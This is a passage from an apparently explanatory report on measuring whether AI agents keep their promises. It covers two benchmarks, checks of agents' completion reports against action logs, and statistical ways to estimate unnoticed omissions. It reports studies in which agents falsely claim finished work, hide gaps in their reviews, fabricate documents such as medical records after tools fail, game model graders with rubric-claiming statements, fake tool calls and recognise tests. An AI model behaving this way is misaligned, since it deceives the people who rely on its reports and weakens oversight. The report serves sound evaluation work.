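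One of these cases was the food business with the overlapping appointments. After the specific reminder, Gemini asked its question on Day 22, the last day allowed. It carried out the approved solution on Day 27, five days late. An evaluator who measured whether the reminder restarted work would record a success, but the business had already missed its deadline.

A reminder's timing should therefore depend on the remaining steps. The latest useful moment is the deadline minus the time those steps take, including any wait for other people. If the mailbox agent already has the warehouse's answer, a reminder at 16:00 on Thursday leaves enough time. If it still has to ask, and the warehouse usually takes a day to reply, the reminder has to come before 17:00 on Wednesday.

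### VibeLifeBench: changes that nobody announces

OptionWorld gives the agent new events every day. *VibeLifeBench* (Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, 2026), as well as sending the agent events, changes the simulated world without telling it. Its 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip or pursuing a rental dispute, have a median length of 29 simulated days. User messages, notifications and news from outside services each give the agent a turn to act. Another 1,483 changes happen without giving it a turn, so the agent discovers them only if it checks again during a later one.

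In one task, an agent plans a 20-day trip to Japan for a woman and her parents. When the airline changes the aircraft, the agent should choose new seats. It should also point out, before anyone picks a flight, that the mother's passport expires too soon for the trip. All seven models had trouble with both.

A program scores each task using fixed checks, with a median of 58 per task. The checks read only the bookings, files, sent emails and replies that the agent leaves behind. Each check has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that the agent earns. Serious failures, such as exceeding a fixed budget, lower the score the most.

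Each model attempted every task three times. The average score below is out of 100. The other columns show the percentage of checks passed, and the last two include only checks made at particular stages of a task.

| Model | Average score | Checks on adapting to changes | First third of the task | Last third of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 32.0% | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 | 26.7% | 47.4% | 33.1% |
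| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 | 26.8% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 | 27.1% | 46.8% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.4 | 23.5% | 45.9% | 32.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.6 | 19.6% | 42.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.1 | 18.5% | 42.6% | 27.4% |

The column on adapting to changes is the closest thing the benchmark has to a separate result for unannounced changes. The benchmark's developers sorted the checks by keywords in their names, so the category is approximate. The column also can't show that agents failed because the changes were unannounced. To test that, an evaluator would have to run the same task twice, once with a notification of the change and once without.

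Every model did worse in the last third of a task than in the first, but the later checks differ from the earlier ones and often depend on earlier work. An agent that never booked a hotel will also fail a later check on whether it moved the booking. Longer tasks didn't have lower scores, which is another reason to doubt that agents simply get worse the longer they run.

Some checks may be too strict. All models almost always failed the checks that require a particular lasting record or a link between records from different stages. An agent that handled a change sensibly but recorded it in another form could lose credit. Claude Opus 5 may therefore have done more than a third of what its users needed, despite its average score of 32.5.

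DeepSeek V4 Pro came last here but second in OptionWorld. The two tests use different harnesses and possibly different model versions, and they also reward different things.

### Partial credit or a confirmed outcome

VibeLifeBench gives partial credit, while OptionWorld's success rate counts only confirmed outcomes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that use a computer, makes the usual argument for partial credit, which is that pass-or-fail scoring treats an agent that made no real progress the same as one that missed only the final check.

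Suppose a customer asks a mailbox agent for a report by a deadline. An evaluator gives the agent one point each for storing the deadline, contacting the warehouse and following up for an answer, and three points for sending the report on time. An agent that does everything except send the report scores 50%, and so does one that sends it on time but skips the other three steps. Only the second agent gave the customer her report, so the evaluator should use the confirmed outcome to measure follow-through and the intermediate points to find out what went wrong.

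### Model graders or fixed checks

OptionWorld needs a grader that can interpret text, because no simple program can decide whether an agent has understood a problem. Two language models reviewed each run without knowing which system had produced it, a program checked times and receipts, and people examined all 144 runs. In a sample of 33 runs, the two models agreed on 99% of judgements about whether the agent had recognised the problem and 92% of judgements about whether its action was suitable.

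Unresolved disagreements were counted as failures. If every failure with any uncertain score were really a success, Qwen's success rate would be 64% instead of 36%. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that small differences between systems mean little.

Fixed checks always give the same verdict on the same record, but the verdict can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) identified 11 errors in the fixed checks of a customer service test. In eight, the check failed an agent that had done the work, and in three it passed one that hadn't. In one of those three, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without starting either return. The agent passed because the check only required the database to be unchanged. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a review of 1,302 runs by web agents in which rule-based checks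 also undercounted successes.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that a fixed check comparing the final database with the goal avoids the errors a model judge would miss, but even a correct check can't show where the agent's behaviour went wrong.

### Which abandoned matters each benchmark would miss

| What the agent does | OptionWorld | VibeLifeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a problem but waits because of its own rule | Detects the failure and can identify the cause | Detects the missing result but not the cause |
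| Drops one of many matters | Counts a complete failure for that matter | Deducts only the weight of the failed checks |
| Makes a temporary fix and never returns to the problem | Can miss it | Detects it if a later check covers the problem |
| Breaks a promise it made on its own initiative | Misses it unless it concerns a listed matter | Misses it unless a check happens to cover it |
| Stops waking up | Can't test it | Can't test it |

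OptionWorld handles temporary fixes poorly because it counts a success as soon as the user's option is safe, even if the underlying problem remains. In one case, Astra found that a user had agreed to be available for 24 hours a week, while an official portal listed 35. Astra got approval, submitted a correction request and received confirmation that the user's option was safe, but the two records still disagreed. If Astra had forgotten about the mismatch after that, it would have kept full credit.

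Like ordinary benchmarks, both start the agent's runs themselves, so neither measures attendance. Their fixed lists also leave out most promises the agent makes while working, including those it has no means of keeping.

An evaluator of the mailbox agent can combine the two methods. A fixed check of the sent folder finds the customers who didn't get a report on time. If the agent kept 22 of 40 promises, a reviewer then traces the other 18 cases back through the log to the last step the agent completed.

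## Checking reports of finished work against the record

On Thursday evening the mailbox agent might write to the staff, "All of today's tasks are done." An evaluator who accepted this would record perfect follow-through, even though the customer never heard about her parcel. The agent can write that sentence whether or not it did the work. It is also likely to leave out any promise it has forgotten, which is the kind of failure the evaluator is looking for.

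Three kinds of evidence can replace the agent's word.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Action log: the harness's record of each tool call and its result | That the agent opened a message or, if the log is complete, that it never did | That the action had the intended effect |
| State of the environment: the order database or the mail server | That a refund exists now | That this agent made it, or that the agent read anything, since reading changes nothing |
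| Artifact: the digest or file the agent delivered | That it exists, and what is in it | That its contents are true |

Artifacts are the easiest of the three to check and can be the most misleading. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents whose tools or source files had failed. In the worst cases, the agents made up whole documents, such as medical records, saved them under the requested filenames, and analysed them as if they were real downloads. A monitor that checks only whether the expected file exists would pass this work.

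### Reviews that agents didn't finish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with their action logs. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code, one mathematical proofs, and one a software team's backlog. The agent is also asked to explain how it scoped its review. Each task contains one to four planted defects, including a backup job that fails but reports success.

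The test of whether an agent opened a file is lenient. It counts a file as opened if any tool call, even a search, returns a single line that appears in no other file. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A program worked out which files these were, and a language model then sorted the agents' reports into three groups:

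- **Admitted gap.** The agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
- **Undisclosed gap.** The agent neither mentioned the gap nor claimed a full review.
- **False completion claim.** The agent claimed to have read files in full when it had left at least one of them unopened.

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it makes a false claim or doesn't disclose a gap. Reports were misleading for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, with false claims in 52.8% and undisclosed gaps in 27.5%.

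| Model | All files opened | Admitted gap | Undisclosed gap | False claim | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

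Grok did not disclose the gap in 66% of its incomplete reviews and made a false claim in another 10%. Counting only false claims would rank it as the most honest of the twelve models. Opus 5 never left a gap undisclosed and had the lowest misleading rate.

Agents that made false claims missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents with undisclosed gaps missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, which may account for part of the difference.

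An agent can also open a file without reading most of it. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough review, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general.

### What delegation changed

In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate part of the review to subagents or prohibited them from doing so.

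| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work, and the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But the number of admitted gaps fell much faster, from 66 to 12, so a reader of an incomplete review was less likely to learn that it was incomplete. The increase in the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports came from the three Claude models, since the GPT models' share was already above 90%.

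A report of finished work may be wrong because the main agent wrote it from its subagents' summaries without checking them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that agents sometimes reran a colleague's calculations but never verified its statements about the environment. If the mailbox agent asks another agent to write to the customer, the evaluator should look for the message itself, because the second agent's claim to have sent it also needs checking.

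### Claims of success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses a program to check agents' claims to have completed tasks against the state of the environment. The paper calls a mismatch "false success". For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, suits this comparison because some of its agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote either status, it wrote "success" in 75.8%. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These are old models, and Advani used only two of the four agent designs because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished.

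Among newer models tested on tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, false success made up 36% of failures, ranging from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Most runs succeeded, so false success occurred in only about 6% of all runs. Qwen often reasoned in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Agents made false claims in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that a second party who can see the outcome discourages false claims, or at least exposes the failure before the agent makes one. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only the telecom domain allowed such a check, and it differed from the other two in other ways.

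### Why model graders believe confident reports

Advani also tested whether five language models could detect false success from the record of a run. He measured how often a model rated a false success as more suspicious than a real success when given one of each. Guessing would give 50%. The best combination of model and prompt reached 64%, and supplying the full task specification didn't improve that result.

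The graders relied on confident wording. They rated runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete, regardless of what had happened. When Advani compared runs where the agent wrongly claimed success with runs where it admitted failure, the graders found the false claim more suspicious in only 18% to 30% of pairs.

Removing the final message helped little. On AppWorld, the graders saw only a list of actions, and they took a long, complex list as a sign of success even if the agent had looked things up without changing anything.

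If staff could review 10% of runs on tau2-bench, a simple statistical program trained on labelled runs would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model grader. But half of its alarms were false, and it worked less well when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones. It also relies on surface patterns, so an agent that changed its wording could evade it.

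The graders were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they judged a whole run at once. A study of real coding work shows that newer models do better when they check one claim at a time.

### What coding agents misreport

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and coding agents. They first collected claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. They could classify 339 of these claims, some in more than one category.

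| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reports 14 open tasks when there are ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It presents a guess about the cause of a fault as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reports that a new version is running well, based on a check of the old version |

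Claims of completeness were the largest group within overstated success, at 32.4% of all claims. In the "Done" example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it delivered the result to a different branch from the one the developer was waiting for. An evaluator who checked only whether the tests had passed would have agreed that the work was done.

The unfaithful claims that users notice may differ from the ones they miss, so Yang and colleagues also sampled 435 work reports regardless of whether a user had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. The conversations came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may be different in company projects.

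Even a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, checked the reports against the records of the work more accurately when given a specific procedure. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that human annotators had identified. When told to extract each claim and check it for the known types of error, it found 87%, and the share of its flagged claims that were unfaithful rose from 79% to 91%.

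In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents' admissions of partial failure were more reliable than their claims of success. The researchers asked the agents to build other agents and checked 61 final reports against the records. Nine reports contained false claims of completion, while the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

### Finishing without reporting

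An agent can also do the work and never report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that move through simulated houses and do tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agents see only camera images, and nothing tells them whether an action worked. They must end each task with a report, which a program compares with the state of the house.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. Doubao both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1%, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it ran out of steps without reporting, mostly because it kept moving around the house.

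Agents also often reported success falsely. In 65% to 88% of these cases, depending on the model, they had made no progress.

How serious an unreported success is depends on the mailbox agent's duty. If the agent issues a refund but omits it from the evening report, the customer still has her money, although a colleague might issue a second refund. If the agent finds the parcel and tells nobody, it has broken its promise to report back.

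### Possible causes

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of success. A grader who sees only the final message may give a lower score to an agent that admits a partial review than to one that claims a full review. Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to distinguish the work they did from the work they reported. OverclaimBench tests neither explanation, but lack of context space is an unlikely cause, because the largest set of files took up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models.

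Some outside evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed the process while training small models to produce single written answers, not agent work. They rewarded the models using scores from a model grader. One model learned to write statements such as "The response meets the rubric criteria" without supplying the required content. When the researchers told the grader to ignore such statements, that model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a second model, which had the same reward but different preparatory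 training, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Training with a grader that credits claims can therefore teach a model to make false ones, but does not always do so.

There is also direct experimental evidence that models make false reports when a tool fails but reports success. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable answer. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest response under the study's main prompt. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest, and most of these presented a value the tool hadn't supplied. Dishonest responses across all failure types fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when the model had to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked.

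This can't explain the OverclaimBench results, since the files were available and the tools worked, but it is relevant to the expired password. If the harness returns the login page as an ordinary result, the agent may report that the mailbox is empty, so the harness should return an error instead.

### Checking a report step by step

An evaluator can check the agent's evening report in four steps:

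1. Go through the list of things due and mark each item as done or missed, using the log, the state of the environment and the artifacts. Do this before reading the agent's report.
2. Split the report into separate claims. "Handled the parcel case" might mean that the agent found the parcel, wrote to the customer, or both.
3. Match each claim to evidence about the same customer, version and time.
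4. For each missed item, record whether the agent admitted the gap, left it undisclosed or claimed to have done the work.

The first step is necessary because a report that omits a gap contains no claim about it to extract. For the third step, *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A program copies the raw records, but a language model infers the links, so a reviewer should open the record before relying on a link.

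The log also has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Suppose that on Thursday the mailbox agent reports, "Digest sent, purchasing told about the new price, parcel customer updated."

| Item due | Agent's report | Record | Result |
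|---|---|---|---|
| 88 mailbox checks | Not mentioned | 86 checks in the log | Undisclosed gap |
| Digest | Sent | Sent at 08:00 | Correct |
| Price change | Purchasing told | Message sent at 11:50 | Correct |
| Stock enquiry | Not mentioned | Answer sent at 15:30 | Done but not reported |
| Parcel report | Customer updated | No message | False completion claim |

If the agent had written "I haven't told the parcel customer anything yet", the last row would be an admitted gap. The agent's follow-through on promises would still be one out of two, but the staff could have written to her that evening.

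### Why admitted gaps need a lower penalty

Suppose an evaluator deducts *a* points for an admitted gap and *h* points for a hidden one, whether undisclosed or covered by a false claim. The evaluator always learns of an admitted gap but finds a hidden one only with probability *q*. Admitting the gap costs the agent *a* points, and hiding it costs *qh* points on average. Honesty is the cheaper choice only if:

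h > a ÷ q

Suppose the evaluator finds a quarter of hidden gaps and deducts one point for each gap that it finds or the agent admits. The agent then loses one point for admitting a gap but only a quarter of a point, on average, for hiding one, so training on this score would teach it to hide gaps. Admitting a gap gives the better average score only if the deduction for a hidden gap that is found is more than four points. The required deduction depends on *q*, the share of hidden gaps the evaluator finds. For missing messages, *q* is close to 1 because a program that searches the sent folder will find nearly all of them. It is much lower when an agent claims to have read something carefully.

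The penalty for an undisclosed gap shouldn't be much smaller than the penalty for a false claim, or the agent could improve its score just by saying less. Admitted gaps must still count as misses in the follow-through rate, because otherwise the agent could skip its work every day and keep a high rate by admitting it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a similar separation in training. The model produces a confession, separate from its main answer, in which it admits to undesirable behaviour. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault there doesn't lower the main answer's score.

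An agent could exploit a low penalty for admissions by ending every report with "some tasks may be incomplete". An admission should therefore count only if it names the unfinished item and the record confirms that it is unfinished. To test whether a scoring system handles this correctly, Yang and colleagues propose that the evaluator write three reports about the same work: one that overstates what the agent did, one that is accurate, and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting.

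## Estimating the omissions that nobody noticed

The list of things due will leave out some of the mailbox agent's promises, and no one on staff reads every message, so if the company knows of 22 omissions in a month, there were probably more. An evaluator can estimate how many by sending the agent artificial test events, auditing a random sample of duties, or comparing two independent reviews.

These methods come from airports, medicine, software testing and wildlife research, and applying them to the mailbox agent is only a proposal. Research on language model agents has used parts of them. For example, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files of OverclaimBench, and Anthropic has searched its records twice for the same kind of incident.

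### Artificial test events

Site reliability engineers send synthetic probes to live services. A probe is an artificial request, such as a login or a dummy order, that a program makes at regular intervals. The engineers know what response each probe should produce, so they can see at once when it doesn't come.

For the mailbox agent, the probes could be emails from invented customers. Suppose 600 real messages arrive in a month, each needing an answer, and the evaluator mixes in 50 test messages. The agent fails to answer five of the 50. If it overlooks real messages at the same rate, then:

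Estimated omissions = real duties × missed test events ÷ all test events = 600 × 5 ÷ 50 = 60

If the staff know of 22 omissions, about 38 went unnoticed. The estimate is rough, because five misses in 50 test messages are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%, or 20 to 130 omissions in total. Sending 500 test messages would narrow the range but nearly double the agent's workload, which might cause more misses.

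Test events are especially useful for rare duties. If the supplier changes a price twice a month, a year provides only 24 real cases, but the evaluator can show the agent a copy of the page with a new price as often as needed. Somebody then has to intercept the agent's alerts before the purchasing staff act on a false price.

Airports use test events on a large scale through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a prohibited item, and the system reveals whether it was a test. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar operators and factory inspectors.

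*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined nearly 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the test images also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the images are useful for comparing screeners. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. If the mailbox agent's test messages are also easier than real ones, the estimate of 60 omissions is too low.

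The screeners' scores on test images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or more familiar with the images. An agent that keeps notes between runs could also become familiar with repeated test messages, so the evaluator should keep writing new ones. Airports tell screeners which images were tests, but the company shouldn't tell the agent which messages were tests, because the harness may carry that information into later runs.

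### Whether test events look real

The main threat to the validity of test events is that the agent may recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. By their ratings, 34% were technically flawed or unrealistic images, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

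A test email can look just as odd if its sender has no order in the database and no earlier correspondence. The evaluator can add an order and earlier emails, but language models may still detect other signs of a test.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently from usual, so its results on seeded events may not represent its ordinary work.

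A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate measurement, for which Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity. Anthropic scored 43% of its audit transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, an evaluator can't correct a score for the change.

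AISI built a more realistic test, a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. But Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could distinguish evaluation scenarios from deployment.

The company could also copy the airports' covert tests by having a few people place real orders, write to the mailbox in their own words and record whether they get an answer. If the agent answers 95% of the test messages but only 85% of the messages from these people, the test messages are probably too simple or too easy to recognise.

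### Random audits

An audit avoids the problem of recognition because it uses real duties and happens afterwards. The evaluator draws a random sample of the month's duties and traces each one to its outcome.

Suppose the audit finds no misses. The miss rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have contained only duties that the agent did. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n audited duties is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

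(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of n duties finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 audited duties without a miss to support a miss rate of 1% or less.

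An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of having no misses in 300 audited duties. The table shows how the upper bound changes when the audit does find misses.

| Misses found | 95% upper bound with 300 audited duties | Audited duties needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 770 |

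The evaluator should set the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding duties to the sample until the result looks good will sometimes pass an agent that should fail.

If the true rate is very close to the limit, sampling becomes impractical. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that when the true rate is 1%, getting an expected 95% upper limit of 1.1% takes about 29,800 observations. The mailbox agent has only 2,880 checks a month, and a program can review all of them. Audits make more sense for duties that a person has to judge, such as whether a reply answered the customer's question.

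The formula also assumes that the audited duties are independent. Suppose the evaluator saves time by choosing ten days and auditing 30 mailbox checks on each. If an outage usually affects most of a day, 30 checks from one day provide little more information than one. With m checks per day and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is:

Effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An audit that finds no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* gives upper bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, because the children had several dental treatments each and no recorded harm. For the mailbox agent, the same three values give upper bounds of 1%, 14% and 26%. Drawing the 300 checks at random from the whole month makes it possible to bound that month's miss rate without knowing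 ρ, although next month's rate may differ.

### Sampling from what was due

The evaluator must draw the sample from all the tasks that were due, not just those the agent logged. Suppose the agent opens 540 of the month's 600 messages, logs them and answers them all. An auditor who draws 300 cases from the log will find no misses and report an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, although the agent missed 10% of the messages. A sample of 300 from the mail server would include about 30 messages that the agent never opened.

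To check promises, the auditor should sample whole conversations instead of the evaluator's incomplete list. The auditor has to use the separate price record as the source of the sample when checking the supplier's page.

Anthropic had a problem of this kind when it investigated whether Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic couldn't have found by reading the original 141,000 more carefully.

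### Why reviewers overlook rare failures

Even with the right sample, a reviewer may read a case and fail to notice the omission. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a reviewer notices only a share d of the misses in the sample, the rule of three becomes:

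Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

With d = 70%, 300 audited duties support a miss rate of only 1.4%, and the evaluator needs about 430 to support 1%.

Reviewers become less reliable as they work. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They detected roughly 10% to 15% fewer after about half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it can start sooner when the task is demanding. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which the detection rate of airport screeners with a high workload had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection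 at Security Checkpoints*.

Rarity also makes omissions harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In an audit, this prevalence effect means that the better the agent is, the less likely a reviewer is to notice its remaining failures.

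These experiments involved dials and pictures, so the figures may not carry over to reading emails. Still, it makes sense for reviewers to work in short sessions and to leave simple searches of the sent folder to a program. Fatigue won't affect a model grader that starts each case in a new conversation, but the grader may miss the same kind of omission every time.

### Planting known omissions

The evaluator can measure how much a reviewer misses by planting omissions in the records. *Software Quality* credits the method to Harlan Mills of IBM, who proposed it for software in 1972. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for faults without knowing which ones are artificial. If the testers find s of the S planted faults and r real ones, then:

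Estimated real faults = r × S ÷ s

In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimate is 219 × 100 ÷ 73 = 300 real faults, of which 81 are still in the program.

For the mailbox agent, the evaluator could copy 25 conversations that the agent handled properly, delete its reply from each copy, and mix the copies into the records for review. Suppose the reviewer notices 15 of the 25 planted omissions and finds 30 real ones. The estimated total is 30 × 25 ÷ 15 = 50 real omissions, including 20 that the reviewer overlooked. Planting cases also makes omissions more common in the records, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

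The method assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports an objection from the software engineer John Musa and his co-authors that planted faults are much easier to find. Planted omissions may also be easier to find in the mailbox. A deleted reply leaves an obvious gap, but a promise that the agent really broke may be only half a sentence in a long exchange about something else.

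### Comparing two independent reviews

Capture–recapture needs no planted cases. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. In 1973, S. L. Basin adapted it to software by having two people test the same program and treating the errors the first tester found as the marked animals.

Suppose two reviewers separately read all of the mailbox agent's conversations for the month. The first finds 30 omissions and the second finds 20, with 12 in common.

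| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 12 | 18 |
| First reviewer missed it | 8 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all omissions, the 20 finds imply a total of 50:

Estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together the reviewers found 12 + 18 + 8 = 38 omissions, which leaves about 12 that neither saw. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, show how to estimate the number missed by both directly. If the reviews are independent, it is 18 × 8 ÷ 12, which is also 12. For small counts they favour Chapman's version, which adds one to each reviewer's total and to the overlap, then subtracts one from the result. This gives an estimated total of 31 × 21 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 49. Even under ideal conditions,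 counts this small are compatible with any total from 38 to about 61.

The estimate is too low when neither reviewer could have found some of the omissions. Suppose the agent also broke 30 promises it made by telephone, and neither reviewer had the call records. The estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 80.

The bias also appears when some omissions are merely harder to spot than others. Suppose there are 100 omissions, 40 obvious and 60 subtle, and each reviewer finds 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 28 + 6 = 34. Both reviewers find about 20 of the same omissions, so the formula gives 34 × 34 ÷ 20, or about 58, instead of 100. Because nearly all of the shared omissions are obvious ones, each reviewer appears to have found 59% of all omissions, when the true figure is 34%.

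The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on night-time messages and the other on refunds, they will find few of the same omissions, which inflates the estimate.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on eight requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. It usually underestimated the number of defects. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best version was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the recommended versions were typically off by between 5% and 16%.

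El Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors to decide whether a document needs another inspection. In their simulations, Chapman's version helped with that decision and did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. The company could likewise treat an estimate of 12 unseen omissions as a good reason for another review, though it would be a poor basis for stating that there were exactly 50 omissions in total.

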